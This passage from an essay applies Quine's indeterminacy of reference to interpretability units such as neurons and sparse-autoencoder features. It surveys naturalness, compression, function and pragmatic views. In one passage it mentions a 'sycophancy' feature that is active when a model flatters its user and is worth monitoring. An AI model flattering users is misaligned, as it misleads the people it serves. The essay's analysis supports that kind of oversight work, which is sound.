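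Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that first led researchers to talk of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there, some later neuron would have to recover it from that combination of neurons, and Cammarata found none that did. Looking inside the network settles this question about units, which nobody could answer from its inputs and outputs.

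Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A second model simulated how neurons fire from written descriptions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an answer. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. In Part 2, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

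The sparsity figure may not be typical. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts on each token raised loss by 2.9%. For the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest.

If neurons are the right units, researchers should start with them when seeking a dictionary for the layers that contain them. That would undermine the third premise of the argument for relative reference, which says that nothing selects one dictionary as correct. The residual stream may still need learned dictionaries. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is greater, but not in the neurons. A neuron that responds to rabbits is also open to the same rival labels as an SAE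 feature that does.

### Many explanations of one small network

Causal tests can identify a network's units only if few explanations pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. The researchers tested two:

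| A | B | A or B | not both | XOR: both gates on | A without B | B without A | XOR: either gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two XOR algorithms always give the same outputs but differ in their intermediate steps, so only a test inside the network could show which one it uses. Interchange interventions did not show this, because Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of mapping the two algorithms onto the network's neurons that gave perfect results, including some for each algorithm. They did not try 54 other XOR algorithms of similar depth in this example.

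They also worked in the other direction, starting from circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations that consistently assigned its neurons to logic gates, for a total of about 45,500.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

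Some of these explanations conflict less than the counts suggest. A network may have several circuits that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as an aeroplane may be able to fly on either of its engines, and in that case it has all of them. The interpretations also reduce each neuron's activity to two values. A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has activity 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. "Adds its inputs" describes the neuron better than either and explains why both seemed to fit.

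Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and help people control it, so there's no harm in having many. That may be enough for an engineer, but it leaves unanswered what a particular neuron represents. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out, and they doubt that it makes sense to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. They have more hope for stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network, with a justification for anything left out. They accept that real language models may not have the problem, but say someone would need to show why it disappears with scale. So far this looks like underdetermination, because the explanations passed the tests researchers normally use and stricter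 ones might eliminate many of them.

### Mappings that fit anything

In the XOR experiment, each step of the algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers often relax this requirement by first passing a layer's activations through an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses them in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation or something equally simple, because researchers assume that networks represent information along straight directions.

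Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under all interchange interventions. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can,
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer,
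- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output,
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps, and
- the network solves the task.

Because each activation belongs to exactly one input, a complex enough map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and make each swap produce what the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

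Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", after the text has introduced both people. With a non-linear map, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights with 100% accuracy at every size tested, even though these models could not do the task. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy over training followed the model's performance on the task.

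The result resembles the defence of Quine against Evans, that one can always save a strange translation by making further adjustments. Evans had replied that such a translation does not explain how speakers understand new combinations of words. A similar reply applies here, because Sutter and colleagues' map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and suggest that generalisation should be central to causal tests. However, their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a map can pass a weak test of generalisation without revealing how the network works.

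One could also insist on linear maps, since they tracked what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear representations, but admit they can't justify it formally. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, this made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. It also found that plain rotations, which are more restrictive, failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

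Geiger and colleagues warn that looser maps may let in too many claims about what a system represents. An example of theirs shows how much depends on the choice. Two circuits each take four inputs and check whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and whether those two answers are the same:

- In circuit M, B₁ records whether the first pair match and B₂ whether the second pair match. The output C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal.
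- In circuit M*, D₁ records whether the first pair match, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

We can turn M* into M with a one-to-one mapping in which B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The circuits then agree under every intervention if we translate the interventions too. But holding B₂ at 1 in M corresponds to rewiring D₂ in M* so that it copies D₁. If we allow only interventions that set one part to a fixed value, the circuits are different, and we can tell which one a device contains by testing its parts.

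Which units a network has therefore depends on which interventions count as acting on a single part. Researchers who use neurons do not have to invent a criterion, because the network computes each neuron's activity separately. Setting a neuron changes one number in that computation, whereas setting one coordinate of an eight-layer alignment map, the kind that fitted even random networks, can change every number in the layer.

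## What could make one referent the correct one

The label "undetached rabbit part" passes every causal test that "rabbit" passes. If one of them is still the correct label for a feature, something other than causal tests must make it correct. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have suggested several candidates.

One invented case will serve to test them all. A small dictionary has a "rabbit" feature. In a larger dictionary, trained on the same activation vectors, three features take its place:

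| The passage describes | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| a child feeding a rabbit in its hutch | rabbit: 4 | pet rabbit: 4 |
| a rabbit bolting for its burrow | rabbit: 4 | wild rabbit: 4 |
| a cook roasting a whole rabbit | rabbit: 3 | rabbit as food: 3 |

Of every 100 passages that activate the "rabbit" feature, 50 are about pets, 30 about wild rabbits and 20 about food. All the passages involve whole rabbits, so "undetached rabbit part" fits wherever "rabbit" does. A proposal might identify which dictionary contains the model's units, what a given feature refers to, or both.

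### Naturalness

The American philosopher David Lewis posed a version of the interpretation problem that suits neural networks better than Quine's. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. As Chalmers notes, this interpreter can use facts about Karl's internal mechanisms, which Quine's linguist ignored. Lewis also required an interpretation to meet six conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them rules out odd or needlessly complex meanings.

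Even with all these conditions, Lewis did not expect to settle whether a tribe's "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits or to their time slices, because one can give the language "a good grammar of either kind". He accepted that much indeterminacy, but he denied that two interpretations could meet every condition perfectly and still differ radically in the beliefs and desires they assign to Karl.

In his model-theoretic argument (1977), Hilary Putnam considered a theory that is consistent, complete and compatible with all possible evidence. He argued that we can match its words with things in many incompatible ways and keep the whole theory true, much as with Quine's proxy functions. One objection is that only one matching is right, because "rabbit" must be causally connected to rabbits. Putnam replied that this condition just adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret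 "causally connected" along with everything else.

Lewis answered in papers of 1983 and 1984 that the world itself limits the choice. Some properties are natural, meaning that things that have them really are alike. Pieces of gold are alike in this way, unlike things that are "grue" (Nelson Goodman's word for what is green up to some time t and blue after it). For Lewis, among interpretations that otherwise fit, the correct one picks the most natural referents. He denied that this was just more theory, because the referents must actually be natural, however we interpret the word "natural".

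Naturalness can exclude some labels that no finite set of tests can. Consider "rabbit in any text written before 2027, and hamster in any text written later". Every experiment so far fits this label, and after 2027 a version with a later date will still fit. Lewis's view excludes the label because it is less natural than "rabbit". The view also favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part", and presumably over "set whose only member is a rabbit". This is a great advantage, because the other proposals have trouble separating labels that necessarily fit the same inputs.

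The view does less well with the two dictionaries. Pet rabbits and the wild rabbits of Europe belong to one species, while "rabbit as food" groups animals by what people do with them, so "rabbit" looks like the most natural of the four labels. But "rabbit" is the wrong label for a feature that is active only on passages about cooking, even though it is more natural than "rabbit as food". Lewis has to weigh naturalness against fit, and nobody has said how much weight each should get.

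### The shortest description

As a practical counterpart to naturalness, interpretability researchers prefer the description that takes the fewest bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On their account, we understand a series of observations when we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file need not help anyone understand its contents.

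To compare two dictionaries this way, we add up the bits needed to store the directions, to specify which features are active and how strongly, and to correct the remaining error. Suppose each direction has 768 numbers at 8 bits each. The larger dictionary has two more directions than the small one, which cost

2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 bits.

On each rabbit passage it also has to specify which of the three features is active. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this takes on average

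0.5 log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits.

The larger dictionary's finer directions leave a smaller error, which saves, let us say, 4 bits per passage. Subtracting the extra 1.49 bits it uses per passage leaves a net saving of about 2.5 bits. After about 4,900 rabbit passages, this offsets the bits needed to describe its extra directions, and the larger dictionary gives the shorter total description. If the researchers record errors only roughly, the saving from smaller errors may fall below 1.49 bits per passage, and then the small dictionary gives the shorter description however much text they use.

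So the objection that simplicity depends on the choice of measure has some force. The researcher chooses the amount of text and the precision, and changing them does not change what the model represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's principle that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they extend it to the choice of metric that defines precision.

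Counting bits helps even less with labels. "Rabbit" is shorter than "undetached rabbit part" in English, but another language could have a short word for the part and a long phrase for the animal. In Goodman's example, "bleen" applies to what is blue up to t and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue up to t and bleen after it", and would find our word the complicated one. Lewis can reply that we should measure length in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. But he took it as a primitive fact that some properties are perfectly natural, so we cannot use the length of a description to determine which ones they are.

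### What training selected a feature to track

Chalmers divides the principles behind most theories of content into two groups. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to use principles, it represents what it leads the system to deal with or talk about. He reports a widespread view that neither group is enough alone, because information principles work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, and use principles often leave several candidates for what a state represents.

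A feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet seems to satisfy both principles. It activates on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers amplify it, the model keeps bringing up the bridge. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats such evidence as a strong reason to say that language models have reference in a "machine-specific sense". But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature. This leaves open whether the feature refers to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activates in error, or refers to a certain kind of bridge and activates correctly in all these cases.

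According to theories based on function, a state's correct referent depends on what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is pumping because hearts that pumped kept their owners alive. Likewise, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander are the leading defenders of these theories.

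Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not require a selection history, but they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that also make room for error. An activation h(x) represents a property Z if

- h(x) carries enough information about Z for a researcher to train a classifier that reads Z off it,
- removing that information makes the model worse at its task, and
- copying the relevant part of an activation from an input that has Z into a run on one that lacks it makes the model more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

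The "rabbit" feature could pass all three tests with "rabbit" as Z, but it would then also pass them with "undetached rabbit part" as Z, because the two properties occur in exactly the same inputs.

The standard objection to using the history of selection to settle what a signal refers to concerns frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. Where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were flies, so detecting either would have fed the frog. Millikan holds that the signal represents food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs it to indicate. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the detecting mechanism has the function of responding to that. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore misrepresented it on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

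Language models raise the same difficulty. Training strengthened whatever produces the "rabbit" feature because it helped the model predict words such as "hutch", "burrow" and "oven". So training may have selected the feature to track rabbits, or to track text in which those words are likely to come next. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that a language model's function is ambiguous. Its training objective is to predict the next token, which favours a label about text, but people also select models for their capabilities, which leaves room for a label about animals.

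Function is more helpful for choosing between dictionaries. The functions belong to the model, and nobody trained the model to have an SAE's features. If training built separate routes from pets to "hutch", from wild rabbits to "burrow" and from cookery to "oven", the model has three units with different functions. If training built a shared unit that later layers combine with the context, the model has only one unit. Researchers could look for this difference by examining copies of the model saved during training and by running causal tests on the finished model.

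If content depends on history, identical networks may differ in content. Søgaard imagines a language model that is fine-tuned as a chatbot without any change to its weights, because it already performed perfectly. Some philosophers hold that only chatbots refer, since only they learn from human feedback. They have to say that the fine-tuned model refers and the original does not, which Søgaard finds absurd. A defender of function can point out that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history.

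History could also matter through where a model's words came from. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever build on Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to someone because speakers have passed it along a chain that leads back to that person. They hold that how a symbol works inside the network does not determine what it refers to. On a view like this, a model's word "rabbit" could refer to rabbits because ours does. But speakers don't pass features to one another, so it is not clear that a feature inherits a referent. Søgaard also thinks the view is too permissive, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be part of the same chain.

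None of these histories separates "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". Training depended only on numbers computed from tokens, and those numbers are the same under both labels. Rabbits probably explain the text better, because people write about hutches when they have whole animals to house. But both explanations fit the text, and preferring the simpler one depends on something like naturalness.

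### Relations among features

Søgaard thinks that reference has internal causes as well as external ones. The distances between activation vectors may match relations between things, so that the vector for rabbits is closer to the one for hares than to the one for teapots, even though no vector resembles a rabbit. The evidence is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models of two languages without any translated text, and have found simple linear maps from the vectors of language models to those of image models. These results would be hard to explain if the vectors recorded only which words tend to follow which.

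*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly proposes that relations among internal states reduce a representation's ambiguity. It treats a representation as more ambiguous the more evenly probability is spread over its possible interpretations. If a feature had 16 equally likely interpretations, its ambiguity would be log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If its relations to other features excluded all but "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage", its ambiguity would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

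Relations alone do not single out one referent. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that, given enough objects, we can always define relations among them that match a given structure. Søgaard replies that for language models the match is not trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed. This limits what we can do with the vectors, but we can still choose the relations among the things they represent. For example, we can pair each rabbit with the set that contains only that rabbit, do the same for hares and teapots, and call two sets close when their members are close. The vectors then match the sets as well as they match the objects in them.

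Søgaard also requires the relations to be interpretable, that is, to correspond to dimensions we recognise, such as distance in space or one kind including another. Closeness of members may fail this test. But being easy for us to recognise doesn't make a relation the one the model represents, unless ease of recognition is a sign of naturalness.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds the requirement that the match itself explain how the system succeeds at its task. Søgaard reports Frances Egan's objection that deciding which match explains this success involves a pragmatic preference for simplicity. She finds it hard to see how such a preference could determine content in a theory that is supposed to appeal only to natural facts.

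### What all acceptable dictionaries share

We could also count as a fact only what every acceptable dictionary agrees on. Philosophers have treated vague words this way, counting "He is bald" as true if it is true wherever we reasonably draw the line. The documentation of *gavagai*, the package that counts matchings, similarly states that the data determine an equivalence class rather than one correct mapping.

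Applied to the passage about a cook roasting a rabbit, the proposal gives mixed results:

| Claim about the model | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary | Is it a fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It represents something to do with rabbits here | yes | yes | yes |
| It represents the rabbit as food | silent | yes | depends on how we treat silence |
| It has a single unit for all rabbits | yes | no | no |

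Acceptable dictionaries that neither support nor contradict a claim pose a serious problem. If such a dictionary counts against the claim, then adding one crude dictionary to the collection can stop most claims from counting as facts. If it doesn't, then any claim that one dictionary supports and no other contradicts counts as a fact, even if it reflects an accident of a single training run.

Researchers also have to decide which dictionaries are acceptable. They might accept any whose reconstruction error is within a certain margin of the best. If the margin is narrow enough, only one dictionary qualifies and everything in it counts as a fact, but as the margin widens, the acceptable dictionaries come to share hardly anything. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, about half the features recurred in nearly every run, and the region that the unstable features covered was reproducible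 too. But all those SAEs had the same design and width, and allowing other designs and widths would probably reduce the overlap.

Agreement would be a better standard if we had reason to expect good explanations to converge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer one, an extension of Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this twice:

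1. Neural networks predict new cases so well that their internal structure must correspond, at least roughly, to structure in the world. So the model contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation".
2. If a researcher's account of the model predicts its activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the activations are representations, it would be another miracle if that account were far from the ur-explanation.

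They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique. The argument supports realism but does not establish uniqueness, because two different accounts can both be approximately true, as an account of the heart and an account of its cells are. The argument also does not rule out odd labels. An account that replaces "rabbit" with "undetached rabbit part" throughout predicts exactly the same activations, so its success would be just as miraculous. Putnam's own model-theoretic argument makes the same point about theories in general, that even a perfectly successful theory leaves open what its words refer to.

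If we extend the standard to labels and accept every labelling that fits all possible inputs, we cannot single out one label. We can conclude only what the accepted labels have in common, that the feature is active when a rabbit is present. This gives us the content of a whole sentence, "Here is a rabbit", but doesn't settle what the term "rabbit" refers to, just as Quine's linguist could match the native's sentence without settling what the native's term referred to.

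### Dictionaries as frames of reference

Perhaps a feature has a referent only relative to a dictionary, as a body has a velocity only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and the passenger has no real velocity independent of a frame. The comparison is attractive because it would let us keep both dictionaries without treating either as a fiction.

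In physics, however, there are rules for passing between frames. At ordinary speeds the rule is

velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + 30

and subtracting 30 takes us back, so nothing is lost in either direction. Between the two dictionaries, we can go one way by adding up the strengths of "pet rabbit", "wild rabbit" and "rabbit as food" to get the strength of "rabbit". But there is no way back from that number alone, because a strength of 4 on "rabbit" could be 4 on any of the three. We could use the whole small dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector and then run the larger dictionary's encoder on the result, but whatever the small dictionary had failed to reconstruct would still be missing.

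The comparison with frames of reference works better if the two dictionaries are only different axes for the same plane, because a rotation then converts the strengths exactly in both directions. According to the documentation of *gavagai*, tools such as Universal SAE, SPARC and sparse crosscoders look for the correct mapping between dictionaries, while the package itself counts the possible mappings. A relativist needs to know which mapping to apply, as when converting between two frames, and knowing that there are a thousand possible mappings doesn't help with that.

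Physicists treat all uniformly moving frames alike because the laws of physics have the same form in every one. But a network's computation does not have the same form in every set of axes, at least in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

Even an exact rule would not be enough to settle reference. Choosing a frame settles the passenger's velocity, but choosing the small dictionary gives us a direction and a firing pattern without settling whether the feature refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts. We also need a background language to state the label in, which leads to the regress that Quine ended by taking his own language at face value.

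The comparison with physics does hold here. A proxy function, such as one that pairs each rabbit with the set containing only that rabbit, gives an exact and reversible rule for converting one assignment of referents into another. But this works within a single dictionary, and it would work equally well for a neuron or a native's word. The relativity that comes with such rules is therefore relativity to a language, not to a dictionary.

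### Letting the task decide

Many SAE researchers have drawn a more practical conclusion. Leask and colleagues found that SAEs do not give a unique set of units, and they advise researchers either to look for other methods or to choose the SAE size that suits their task. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how closely it matches the network's "real" structure.

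This advice is sensible for the rabbit case. Suppose the editors of a vegetarian website want to find passages that treat rabbits as food. With the small dictionary, they would have to flag all 100 rabbit passages to catch the 20 they want. With the larger dictionary, one feature is enough to find them. Someone who wants every passage about rabbits is better off with the small dictionary, because anyone who overlooks the "wild rabbit" feature in the larger one misses 30 of the 100.

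Interpretability practice gives the pragmatic view some support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and goals. A rough explanation may be enough for crude steering, but a safety guarantee needs a precise one. They also count the assumptions behind every SAE design as human theory. Chalmers, also a pluralist, defends explanations in terms of beliefs and goals because they are useful, but grants that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict better.

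A label can also be useful without naming a referent. Chalmers discusses a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of a model. The feature might help cause the flattery without representing anything, and it would still be worth monitoring.

Usefulness, though, depends on facts the user doesn't control. The "rabbit as food" feature is useful to the editors because it is active on those passages and inactive on the others. If it weren't, its label would be incorrect whatever the editors' purpose.

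A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes want to know what a model represents before they can decide what is useful. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An overseer cannot settle which thought the model represents by choosing the more convenient reading. By contrast, the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" makes no practical difference. A pragmatist can say that "rabbit" is the better label because it is easier to use, but Quine would reply that convenience does not make the other label false.

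### Are human words any better off?

Quine could accept most of these objections and reply that human words are in the same position. A neighbour's "rabbit" is as open to reinterpretation as a native's "gavagai", yet neighbours have no trouble talking about rabbits. If indeterminacy is harmless there, it should also be harmless in a feature's label.

This reply needs an explanation of why communication works so well without determinate reference. People have different nerve endings and learned their words on different occasions, so it is puzzling that a whole community agrees about when to say "Rabbit". *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) describes Quine's eventual answer, that natural selection has given people similar standards for which things look alike, and that these standards fit the regularities of their environment. The plausibility ranking in *Word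 learning under infinite uncertainty* would be another shared bias, and the paper works out how weak it can be while still letting people learn words. Shared biases like these explain why people use the same word on the same occasions, but they don't show that the word refers to rabbits rather than rabbit stages.

Demichelis notes that Wittgenstein raised the problem before Quine, with the invented word "tove", and that machine learning has advanced by a similar method, learning from examples. But a network lacks the evolved standards that make this method reliable for people. *Concept Alignment* (2024) says the gavagai argument challenges the idea that speakers who share a language must share the same concepts. A model might use "rabbit" just as we do and still group things very differently internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a model's concepts "alien" if they cannot be translated into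 human terms at all. They conjecture that few alien concepts matter to a model's behaviour, but offer no argument and ask others to prove or refute it.

Suppose the small dictionary's feature were active on rabbits, about half of all hares and some kinds of slipper. "Rabbit" would be a bad label, and perhaps no English phrase would be a good one. That is a worry for interpretability, but researchers could discover the mismatch by testing the feature on more hares and slippers. Quine's reply concerns labels that already fit every possible input, and for those, the difference between human and artificial standards of similarity doesn't matter.

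Another weakness of the comparison with words is that a speaker's "rabbit" belongs to a language with pronouns, quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and words for identity, all of which Quine thought reference requires. Features could have no referent at all unless researchers find that the model uses them in a similar system.

Anyone who thinks Quine is wrong about words has to explain what makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits, and whether a feature can refer to them too depends on that explanation. If the word refers to rabbits because they are a more natural category than the alternatives, a feature that is active on rabbits can refer to them for the same reason. If reference requires a history of selection, a trained network has one, though of an odd kind. If reference requires a speaker who means something by the word, a feature refers to nothing by itself, and its label describes only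 when it is active and what it does.
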